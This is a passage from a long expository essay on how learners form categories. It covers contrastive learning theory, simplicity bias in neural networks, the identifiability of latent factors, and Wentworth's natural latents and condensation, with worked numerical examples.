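In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) explained this success as a form of clustering. They treated every altered copy of every possible image as a point, and linked two points if a single image could produce both. Two French bulldogs may look very different, but a chain of other bulldogs, each similar to the next, can connect them. Hardly any chains lead from dogs to cats.

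This is close to following density. Suppose the nine lengths are the only ones animals can have, and an alteration shifts a length by up to 1 cm. Altered copies of the 1, 2 and 3 cm animals then overlap, but copies of the 3 cm animal reach only 4 cm, while those of the 6 cm animal start at 5 cm, so the lengths form three separate groups. Shifts of up to 2 cm join the two short groups, and shifts of up to 7 cm join everything. The strength of the alteration therefore works like DBSCAN's radius. The kind of alteration matters too, since a program that changes colours makes a red car and a blue car neighbours.

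Training makes a number called the loss as small as possible. HaoChen and colleagues use the loss

−2 · E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²].

Here E is an average, f(x) is the embedding of a copy x, x⁺ is another copy of the same image, and x⁻ is a copy of an independently chosen image. We multiply two embeddings by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The first term rewards similar embeddings for copies of one image, and the second penalizes overlap between the embeddings of unrelated copies. They proved that minimizing this loss is equivalent to spectral clustering, an older method that finds groups with few links between them.

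Their main theorem needs two assumptions about the links. One is a version of the cluster assumption, that anyone who sees an altered copy can tell its class with an error rate of at most α. The other is that the points form at most m groups, so any division into more than m parts leaves some part with at least a fraction ρ of its links leading outside. If an embedding has more than 2m numbers, the linear classifier's error is then at most about

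α / ρ²,

apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. Halving ρ quadruples this bound, because groups that are only loosely connected inside are easy to split by mistake.

The theorem's only assumption about the network is that it can represent a solution with the lowest possible loss.

### The same data and loss with different networks

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) objected in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that the network matters a great deal. In their simplest example, each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and only the first few numbers determine the class. An alteration leaves those numbers unchanged and shrinks the rest by a random factor, much as changing a photograph's colours preserves the outline of a dog.

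| Solution | Loss | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect solution | 4.939 | 100% |
| A useless solution | 4.939 | 50% |
| Flexible network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Flexible network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two solutions are mathematical constructions, and the others came from training. The linear network, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, had the worst loss but by far the best accuracy of the trained networks.

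The useless solution is possible because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so every altered copy can be traced to a single input, and each input forms its own group. We can then swap embeddings between inputs without changing the loss, since copies of the same input stay together, but the swaps scramble any relation between the embeddings and the classes. Density in this example only separates the inputs from one another, so we can't use it to tell which inputs belong together.

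Saunshi and colleagues argue that real images are close to this situation. They took 5,000 photographs from one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained a network to match altered copies to their originals. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies.

This is weaker evidence against the clustering account than it seems. HaoChen and colleagues already accepted that two photographs in a data set almost never share an altered copy. Their chains run through all possible photographs, most of which nobody has taken, so distinguishing 5,000 actual ones doesn't show that the chains are broken.

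Another experiment avoids this problem by deliberately breaking the chains. Saunshi and colleagues added to each photograph a few pixels that identified it but barely changed how it looked. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. But the transformer's and Mixer's embeddings were almost useless for telling the ten classes apart. The convolutional network didn't use the extra pixels, and its embeddings separated the classes well.

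All three kinds of network gave similar results with the usual full set of alterations, but they differed more when the researchers stopped cropping the images. The researchers found a similar pattern in news articles. A simple network that only registers which words appear sorted articles into four topics with about 90% accuracy under every alteration they tried, while a transformer did badly under some of them.

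### A case with four groups

The loss doesn't distinguish between such solutions, so something else must determine which one the network learns. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) showed that a network with limited capacity recovers only the groupings it can represent. One of its examples has four groups at the corners of a square, which we can turn into a small worked case.

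Suppose animals are small (−1) or large (1), and pale (−1) or dark (1). All four combinations are equally common, and no alteration turns one combination into another. Each embedding has two numbers. The loss is zero if copies of the same animal have the same embedding, the square of each number averages 1, and the product of the two numbers averages zero.

| Animal | Size and colour | Size and size × colour |
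|---|---|---|
| Small, pale | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Small, dark | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Large, pale | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Large, dark | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both columns of embeddings have a loss of zero. A linear classifier can separate pale animals from dark ones using the second number of the embeddings on the left. It can't separate them using the embeddings on the right, because the pale animals are at two opposite corners and the dark ones at the other two. From those embeddings it can instead recover the category "small and pale, or large and dark", which has the same form as the type II rule in Shepard's experiments.

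A linear network can produce the embeddings on the left but not those on the right, because no weighted sum of size and colour equals their product. It can also produce rotated versions of the left-hand embeddings, from which a linear classifier can still recover size and colour. So the density has four equal groups, and the restriction to weighted sums makes size and colour easy categories, but not the diagonal one. If the embedding had four numbers, a flexible network could give each group its own number, and a linear classifier could recover any division of the groups.

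The number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features and the alterations leave five of them unchanged. HaoChen and Ma proved that if the network is linear, embeddings of five numbers are enough for a linear classifier to recover any one of those five features perfectly. An unrestricted network can reach the lowest loss with useless embeddings unless they contain more than 524,288 numbers. Training may never find such a solution, but the loss does not penalize it.

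Other restrictions on a network lead to different groups. For example, a network whose output can't change steeply will merge groups that are close together, even if no alteration connects them. This limit works much like the minimum distance that GPTrace added to stop HDBSCAN from splitting dense regions.

HaoChen and Ma also estimated how well four real networks could divide CIFAR-10 into different numbers of groups. A lower score means fewer links between groups.

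| Network | 10 groups | 100 groups | 300 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.131 | 0.224 | 0.521 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.053 | 0.163 | 0.459 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.080 | 0.138 | 0.340 |
| Vision transformer | 0.072 | 0.168 | 0.389 |

They conclude that the networks can form ten fairly separate groups but not 300. However, the training may partly explain this limit, because Saunshi and colleagues used labels to train the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, and it recognized 5,000 separate photographs. HaoChen and Ma leave the effect of the training method as an open problem.

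### When the alterations leave something out

More recent work confirms that we have to consider the loss and the network together. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) asked when contrastive learning recovers the distances between things as well as the groups, in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. In their experiments, each thing has a hidden position on a sphere, and a fixed formula turns the position into the numbers that the network receives. They scored how well the network recovered the positions from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match, apart from rotating or evenly distorting the whole space).

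Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested a general-purpose network with five formulas. When alterations could move a thing anywhere on the sphere, the network scored at least 0.99 with all five. When alterations always left one coordinate fixed, it scored 0.72 with one formula and between 0.05 and 0.25 with the other four. They proved that in the second case, a distorted map of the positions can have a lower loss than any accurate one. Two copies of a thing always have the same value for the fixed coordinate, so the network can bring them closer together by exaggerating that coordinate and shrinking the others.

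Changing the loss to remove this incentive raised the four low scores to between 0.60 and 0.65 but lowered the other from 0.72 to 0.62. Networks designed to reverse the formula did better, scoring at least 0.88 on the four formulas that have an exact reverse. This shows that the right inductive bias can make up for missing information, as we would expect given that such hidden quantities can't in general be recovered from density alone. But the researchers built the answer into those networks, so we can learn little from their scores about whether an ordinary network has a suitable bias for photographs.

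A comparison on CIFAR-10 used three networks of about 11 million parameters each. The convolutional network did best, followed by the vision transformer and then a plain network that treats an image as an unstructured list of numbers. The gap between the convolutional and plain networks widened when the image alterations no longer included cropping.

### Drawing networks at random

These experiments show that a network's design affects its categories, but not whether networks are generally biased towards simple ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) looks for such a bias in untrained networks. The network took seven yes-or-no values as input and gave one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from inputs to answers. Each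 function defines a category, which consists of the inputs that get the answer "yes".

They set the network's parameters at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each setting produced. If every function were equally likely, we would not expect to see any function twice. In fact, some appeared very often. The probability of the function in rank r, counting from the most common, was close to

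1 / (128 · ln 2 · r).

By this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If the formula holds for all the functions, the most common one is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least common.

The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and measured how well a standard method could compress it. Every very common function compressed to a short string. A function's probability also tracked the length of its shortest logical formula, the measure Feldman used to explain which categories people find hard. Random convolutional networks applied to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images showed a similar relation between probability and another measure of complexity.

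This is strong evidence about random networks, but people use trained ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that, among the functions that fit the examples, training picks each one roughly in proportion to how often random parameters produce it. They also couldn't weaken the bias much, so they couldn't rule out that the networks generalize because of some other property.

### Weakening the bias

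Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias. They used the same kind of task, with seven inputs and 128 input combinations, but a ten-layer network whose units apply the S-shaped function tanh. With tanh, drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve makes complex functions more common, so they varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8.

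The researchers chose a target function, trained the network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. As with Shepard's eight objects, all inputs were equally common, so the density of inputs couldn't guide the network. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs.

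The networks with narrow initial weights made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with wide ones, but both did badly on very complex targets. Compared with the target, the functions learned were usually simpler in the narrow-weight networks and more complex in the wide-weight networks.

The wide-weight networks still strongly preferred simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that they produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This preference wasn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with a description of K bits grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about a trillion times as many 60-bit functions as 20-bit ones. If the probability of each function is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and both classes are equally likely overall. If it is proportional to 2^(−K/2), the 60-bit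 functions are together about a million times as likely as the 20-bit ones. The narrow-weight networks came close to exact cancellation, so their bias has about the same form as the prior 2^(−L) implied by a code that uses L bits for a hypothesis.

The main test was whether this prior could predict the results of training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after training should be proportional to its prior probability times the chance that it fits the examples. A function that gives the wrong answer for a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is about 1 in 850. Mingard and colleagues measured the prior from random, untrained networks and grouped functions by complexity. Their predictions closely matched the complexity of the trained networks' functions for several targets and training-set sizes.

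At least for small networks, this supports the assumption Valle Pérez and colleagues had to make. It suggests that most of the bias is already present in the architecture and the initial weights, and that the training algorithm adds comparatively little.

Another experiment compared this soft bias with a strict limit that excluded every function above a chosen complexity. For a learner with no other bias, the error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target, and rose steadily as the limit was relaxed. The narrow-weight network did almost as well with a loose limit as with the ideal one. A learner with a strong enough preference for simple functions therefore doesn't need to know in advance how complex the right category is.

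The evidence from images is less complete. In the 2023 version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, wider initial weights also led to more errors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Replacing some of the correct digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more biased networks. But the researchers couldn't calculate a full prediction for networks of this size.

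### Relying on the simplest feature

The same bias can make a network ignore useful information. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which several features could each predict the class. One threshold was enough for the simplest feature, but the classes alternated in five bands along the others, so a learner needed several thresholds to use them.

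After training the networks, the researchers scrambled the features to see which ones the networks used. They scored how well the networks separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple feature but stayed at 1 when they scrambled all the complex features at once. The networks had learned nothing useful from the complex features, and adding more of them didn't help. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

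In Yudkowsky's factory, a network like this might learn only that bleggs are blue. It would sort ordinary objects perfectly but have no good basis for sorting a purple egg, even though the egg is furry and flexible. The density of ordinary objects wouldn't reveal the problem, because their colour almost always predicts whether they have fur.

Shah and colleagues used artificial data partly because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have the bias. The bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks can do worse on one group than another, even when both are equally common, because one group is more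 complex for the network.

In photographs, the easy feature is often a surface pattern. The same paper describes earlier work in which Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio filtered images, which changed their surface statistics, and the accuracy of convolutional networks fell sharply. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they named the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified by shape 22% of the time. After training on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture unreliable, the same architecture classified by shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training data.

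Later models behaved more like people. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original conclusion, because a picture with conflicting cues forces a choice between them. They instead removed shape, texture and colour cues separately, and found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance. So the original test shows what a network does when cues conflict, but doesn't show that it ignores shape. None of these tests used the multimodal models of 2026, which may behave differently.

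*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that learners should distrust simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial rule that seems to solve it is probably exploiting a quirk of the data. The paper suggests training a small network first and treating its success as a sign that the data contain a shortcut. This is sensible for recognizing objects in photographs, but a learner can't tell a shortcut from a good simple rule without some idea of how hard the problem is.

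### Where the bias comes from and when it helps

Mingard and colleagues trace most of the simplicity bias to the network before training, but training can add biases too. Rubruck and colleagues trained networks to sort bugs. When a network dropped a feature early in training, that feature produced almost no activity inside the network. Later errors therefore corrected the feature's weights only weakly, which made the exceptions hard to learn.

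In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a bias in how language models represent concepts. The step from the embedding of "king" to that of "queen" is often roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They analysed a simplified version of learning to predict the next word, in which each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts. They proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, makes such steps parallel. The proof doesn't depend on a particular architecture, which is one reason to expect some similarity between different networks' representations, but it requires a simplified loss and conditions such as holding some of the embeddings fixed.

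In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues tested architectures separately from training. They examined networks with random weights, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had, but varied the components. They found that the simplicity bias depends on components such as ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With other components, random networks can favour functions of almost any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they found that widening the range of initial weights weakened the bias with tanh but hardly changed it with ReLU.

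This narrows the earlier claim considerably. Networks with the usual components favour simple functions, and engineers presumably kept those components because they worked well on the problems people cared about. So the bias is partly a result of human selection, much as Quine thought people's sense of similarity was a result of natural selection.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues asked whether a different bias would work better. They had a program learn which function to use in place of ReLU to get the best results on a particular task. For classifying images, the learned functions were very similar to the standard ones. For data in tables, predicting continuous quantities, some arithmetic-like tasks and data with shortcuts, the learned functions favoured greater complexity and performed better than the standard ones.

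Neural networks have often struggled in all these areas, so the result is good evidence that a mismatched bias is part of the reason. It also fits the finding that Mingard's more biased networks lost their advantage on complex targets. However, the program needed examples with known answers to identify which function worked best. A learner that forms categories from unlabelled things has no such answers, so it would need another measure of success, such as how well its categories predict properties it hasn't yet observed.

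## Finding concepts that different learners must share

Two learners can predict unseen things equally well, even perfectly, and still use different concepts. The four kinds of animal in the contrastive-learning example are equally common, and each is small or large and pale or dark. One learner describes each animal by its size and colour. Another uses size and whether the animal "matches", meaning it is small and pale or large and dark. Both learners treat their two properties as independent and each value as equally likely, so both give every kind of animal a probability of 1/4. They therefore agree on the probability of every sample, and no number of animals can show that either is wrong. Yet if one sorts the animals into dark and pale and the other into matching and non-matching, their groupings will differ on half the animals.

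A latent variable is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Size, colour and matching would all be latent variables for a learner that sees only the pixels of photographs.

### Why density doesn't identify the factors

In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that this problem is general. They studied how to recover independent hidden factors from observations that mix them. They showed that if the mixing can follow any smooth formula, there are always infinitely many ways to turn the observations into independent factors.

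Their construction replaces the first measurement with its rank, then the second with its rank among things that have the same first measurement, and so on. For length and weight, this gives an animal's length rank and how heavy it is for its length. Starting with weight instead gives its weight rank and how long it is for its weight. In each pair the two factors are independent, and each pair reproduces the density of lengths and weights exactly.

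Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that knowing how the true factors are distributed doesn't help us identify them. If the true factors are independent, we can convert each one to ranks, stretch the ranks into a standard bell curve, rotate the resulting cloud of points, and then reverse the first two steps. The cloud is round, so it looks the same after any rotation, and the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. But each new factor depends on all the old ones.

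They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using methods designed to separate factors such as an object's shape and position. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Some models did separate the factors well, but the theorem implies that this was due to their inductive biases or to luck, since the density alone couldn't have produced that result.

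Later work has looked for extra assumptions that identify the factors. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) considers learners that predict the next value of a latent variable from earlier ones. If the predictions follow a bell curve, cover the whole latent space and come from an encoding that loses no information, the best solution recovers the true latent variables up to an affine transformation. This means the learner may still shift, stretch, rotate or slant them. A rotation can turn "length" and "weight" into two mixtures of both, so the result doesn't identify the individual concepts.

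Learners can also agree on a representation that doesn't reflect how the data was generated. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if training always produces the same one, apart from a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches a latent variable in the process that generated the data. The paper shows that mild restrictions on the model can ensure statistical identifiability, but structural identifiability requires a similar assumption about the data-generating process.

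*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the "true" latent variables as a formal device. On this reading, an identifiability theorem describes a class of internal structures that fit the available data and assumptions, rather than one correct set of concepts. A learner who wants to communicate may only need to find some concepts that every structure in the class contains.

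### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has spent several years looking for such concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of learner in the same world arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. He originally divided it into three claims: that a small summary of any part of the world contains nearly everything about that part that matters for predicting distant parts, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use them too.

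Collisions between the molecules of a gas in a box quickly destroy any usable information about where each molecule was, but they conserve the total energy. Someone across the room who wants to predict what the gas will do therefore needs its temperature and pressure and can ignore the individual molecules.

Wentworth allows that learners may have different concepts at any given time. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but he expects them to pick it up quickly once they do. He also expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete, so that no natural concept is almost but not quite the same as "tree". When a reader suggested that concepts might vary smoothly between learners, Wentworth answered with a picture of six clusters. Different methods might find six groups, or merge them into three columns or two rows, but they wouldn't find a continuous range of groupings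 in between. This describes the nine animals fairly well, since most methods divide them into two or three groups. It also allows two learners to choose different levels of the hierarchy.

### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one learner can be certain that another learner's concepts contain its own. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability of every combination of values for two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂. Each learner uses a latent variable, Λ, to explain how the parts are related.

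- Mediation: once we know Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by observing those in a distant one.

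The earlier population, half short and light and half long and heavy, gives an exact example. Let X₁ be an animal's length and X₂ its weight. We can tell its kind from either measurement. Length and weight are unrelated within each kind, so once we know the kind, knowing the length doesn't help us predict the weight. The kind is therefore a natural latent. A gerrymandered category, such as animals in the first or third quarter of the lengths, isn't one, because we can't tell from an animal's weight whether it belongs.

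Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latent variable is a mediator, and Alice's concept is a yes-or-no category that both length and weight reveal. Fix the value of Bob's variable, and let p be the probability that the length then indicates "yes". The weight always agrees with the length, so it also indicates "yes" with probability p. But length and weight are now independent, so they must disagree with probability

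2p(1 − p).

Since they never disagree, p has to be 0 or 1. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's category. The same argument works for concepts with more than two values.

So if Alice uses a natural latent, she can be sure that any mediator Bob uses contains it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other mediator gives her this guarantee. Bob could use an animal's length itself as his mediator, because once we know the length there is nothing left to learn about it, and length and weight are then trivially independent. He could equally well use the weight. Alice can therefore be sure her concept will translate only if it can be worked out from the length alone and also from the weight alone, which is the redundancy condition.

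Translation between two learners' concepts may work in only one direction. If Alice uses an animal's kind and Bob uses its exact length, Bob can work out the kind, but Alice can't recover the exact length. If both use natural latents, each can translate the other's concept.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real cases rarely satisfy redundancy and mediation exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows errors, which they measure in bits. The error in redundancy is the uncertainty about the concept that remains after seeing only one part. The error in mediation is the information the parts still share once we know the concept.

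In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the coin's bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch's majority is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

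The theorem guarantees that once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about the majority is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, well below this limit.

In this example, the mediator and the redundant quantity are different, but a natural latent must be both a mediator and redundant. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and we can check how much of it different summaries of the first batch capture.

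| Summary of the first batch | Bits of uncertainty about it after seeing only the second batch | Bits the batches still share once we know it |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, to the nearest tenth | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 | 0 |

A coarse summary is easy to recover from the other batch but leaves much of the relationship between the batches unexplained, while a fine summary explains more but is harder to recover. Larger batches don't remove this conflict, because they also reveal finer differences in the bias that a coarse summary leaves out. If Carol instead knew that the coin came up heads either 30% or 70% of the time, she could almost certainly tell which from either batch. The bias would then be very close to a perfect natural latent.

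### Clusters as natural latents

Clusters can work like Carol's two possible coins. Suppose we also record what each of the nine animals eats, and treat length and diet as the two parts. If the six short animals eat leaves and the three long ones eat insects, the division into short and long is a natural latent. Dividing the short animals again would break redundancy, because their diet doesn't show which of the new groups each one belongs to. If each run of three has its own diet instead, the natural latent is the division into three groups. The division into two would then fail as a mediator, because length would still help predict diet among the short animals.

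So a second feature lets a learner choose a level of the cluster tree without setting a radius or measuring a description. Unlike lengths alone, it shows which differences in length are connected with anything else.

Wider gaps between kinds still make them better natural latents. Suppose two equally common kinds each follow a bell curve on every measurement, and the measurements are independent within each kind. If the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, one measurement leaves about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about an animal's kind. This falls to about 0.09 bits at 4 standard deviations and to less than 0.01 at 6.

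The centre and spread of a single cluster are more like the bias of Carol's original coin. Suppose we catch two batches of 50 animals from one species whose lengths follow a bell curve. The batches are independent once we know the species' average length and spread, and we can estimate the average and spread from either batch with nearly the same result. Wentworth thinks clustering works for this reason, since a cluster is a set of things that become independent once we know a few facts about the set. But each batch gives the average only approximately, so we again face the conflict between coarse and fine summaries.

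### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept, whereas people use concepts at many levels at once. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers whole systems of latent variables. Abram Demski explains the theory with a picture of an information desk in his review, *Condensation* (2025).

Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of the visitor's questions. The score is the total amount of text the clerk fetches. A good library puts whatever several answers have in common into a shared notebook. For example, a notebook on differential equations could serve questions about both fluids and animal populations.

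In the mathematical version, the questions are variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the entropy of each variable, in bits, replaces the amount of text. The length of a specific notebook excludes anything that follows from a more general notebook the clerk has also fetched. The score for a set of questions is always at least the entropy of the answers.

Suppose the desk answers two questions about the short, light animals and the long, heavy ones: which quarter of the length range an animal falls in, and which quarter of the weight range. Each answer takes 2 bits, but both together take only 3, because they share the bit that identifies the animal's kind.

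| How the notebooks are organized | Length only | Weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A separate notebook for each answer | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| A shared notebook for the kind, and one for the rest of each answer | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum for every set of questions, which makes it a perfect condensation. Ordinary compression measures only the space needed to store everything, and by that measure this arrangement and the single notebook are equal. A preference for short descriptions would therefore give a learner no reason here to separate out the concept of a kind.

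Eisenstat's agreement theorem implies that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match. For any set of questions, the notebooks whose tags include all those questions together contain the same information in both condensations, even if the learners express it differently. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the match is approximate, because some information may have moved into notebooks with slightly different tags.

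A larger example has 36 points in a plane. They always form four clusters, arranged in two pairs. The clusters all have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It is efficient for a question about the first ten points, but a question about the 36th alone requires retrieving the information for all 36. Another model generates all 36 points at once from a single list of random numbers, and is efficient only for a question about all the points together.

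A better model has one latent variable for the shape, which applies to all 36 points, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the remaining position of each point. Its score is close to the minimum for most questions. A perfect condensation would require any one point to reveal every latent variable it shares with other points, but a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

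This requirement closely resembles redundancy. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting it in a notebook that serves every question. Conversely, a condensation contains a weaker kind of natural latent for any set of questions. We can recover this latent from all the answers but one, though not necessarily from each answer alone. Similarly, we can estimate a coin's bias quite well from any 999 of 1,000 flips, but we learn little from a single flip. Condensation has the advantage that it can describe both clusters and groups of clusters in one system.

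### What the learners must already share

Neither theory has an explicit simplicity prior, but both need the learners to agree on how to divide the data into parts. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this one of their main objections to Wentworth's programme. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. If the parts are the two positions, we can tell from either one which side the particles are on. But physicists also describe particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. We can't tell the side from the distance, so under this description that information is no longer redundant.

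Our animals' kind also stops being a natural latent if we replace weight with how heavy each animal is for its length, although nothing about the animals has changed.

Wentworth replied that the physical world strongly favours some divisions. What happens in one region of space directly affects only neighbouring regions, so he considers it unnatural to use variables that mix distant regions. Changing the variables within a region does no harm, just as rescaling each feature separately leaves mutual information unchanged. One critic doubted that this was enough, because the centre of mass of many particles mixes distant regions and is still reasonable to measure. A long series of small local changes can also add up to a change that mixes everything.

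Locality is a good guide for choosing the parts of a gas or a set of gears. It is less helpful for deciding whether to describe an animal by weight and length or by weight-for-length and length, since all of these describe the same animal in the same place. The choice of parts therefore has an effect similar to the choice of features in clustering.

The learners also have to observe the same things. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue from what it sees, however well it learns. In condensation, the parts are whatever questions a learner needs to answer, so they depend on its purposes. Demski finds it hard to justify the theory's assumption that visitors ask several questions at once. If they always asked one at a time, the clerks could keep a separate notebook for each answer and would have no reason to share anything. He also notes that the theory ignores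 how much computation is needed.

Even when learners agree on the parts, there may be no natural latent. If each of two parts exactly determines a concept, their joint density must fall into separate blocks, one for each value of the concept. Two correlated measurements that follow a joint bell curve share information, but their density has no gaps, so only a trivial concept can be determined exactly from either one alone. One learner might explain the correlation by an underlying "size", and another might treat one measurement as the cause of the other. Neither learner's concept is guaranteed to translate exactly into the other's.

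Condensation can fail too. Suppose visitors ask whether an animal is large, whether it is dark, and whether its size and colour match. Each answer takes 1 bit, and any two determine the third, so the minimum is 1 bit for one question and 2 bits for two or three. A third question shouldn't require more bits, so no notebook can serve only one question. For one question to need only 1 bit, the notebook shared by the other two has to contain the other bit. That makes three notebooks of 1 bit each, but all three questions together should need only 2 bits, so the notebook that serves all of them would have to contain minus 1 bit. Perfect condensation is therefore impossible here. When a learner can't reach the minimum for every set of questions, it has to decide which sets matter most, and this decision works like a prior.

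When a natural latent exists, minimality can partly replace the simplicity prior used elsewhere. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. Size here is a quantity of information. Its advantage over description length is that it doesn't depend on whether the learner's language has a word for "green" or for "grue". But a learner can still use a larger mediator, as Bob does when he uses exact length. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited capacity will tend to use the smallest one, and that learners who need to cope with missing information will track redundant information. Both suggestions are plausible, but their theorems don't establish either.

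Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a related problem about how learners store information. Suppose Bob's latent variable contains Alice's concept in encrypted form, and nobody has the key. In principle his variable fully determines her concept, but nobody could do the translation. Wentworth agreed that his results didn't cover this problem and said it had become his main subject. The 2025 theorems are still only about information, so they show that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it.

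The critics also complained that the theorems of the time dealt with infinite limits. One theorem described which information survives across unlimited distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it, but noise erases that information long before it reaches another galaxy, and the same is true of the information behind most useful concepts. Wentworth agreed with this too, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper largely answer the objection. Critics also complained that nobody had yet run a major experiment to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small networks and was more interested in finding the right theory than in producing a defensible proof.

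### Whether data swamp the prior

The hypothesis would be much less interesting if learners needed similar priors to arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth has argued that the data should overwhelm the prior for an extremely wide range of priors.

With enough data, learners who start with different priors largely come to make the same predictions. Suppose one person starts out as if they had seen a coin land heads once and tails once, and another as if they had seen 90 heads and 10 tails. After 1,000 flips with 300 heads, they give the next flip a 30.0% and a 35.5% chance of heads. After 100,000 flips with 30,000 heads, they give it 30.0% and 30.1%. Only an extreme prior prevents this, such as one that gives no probability to chances of heads below one half.

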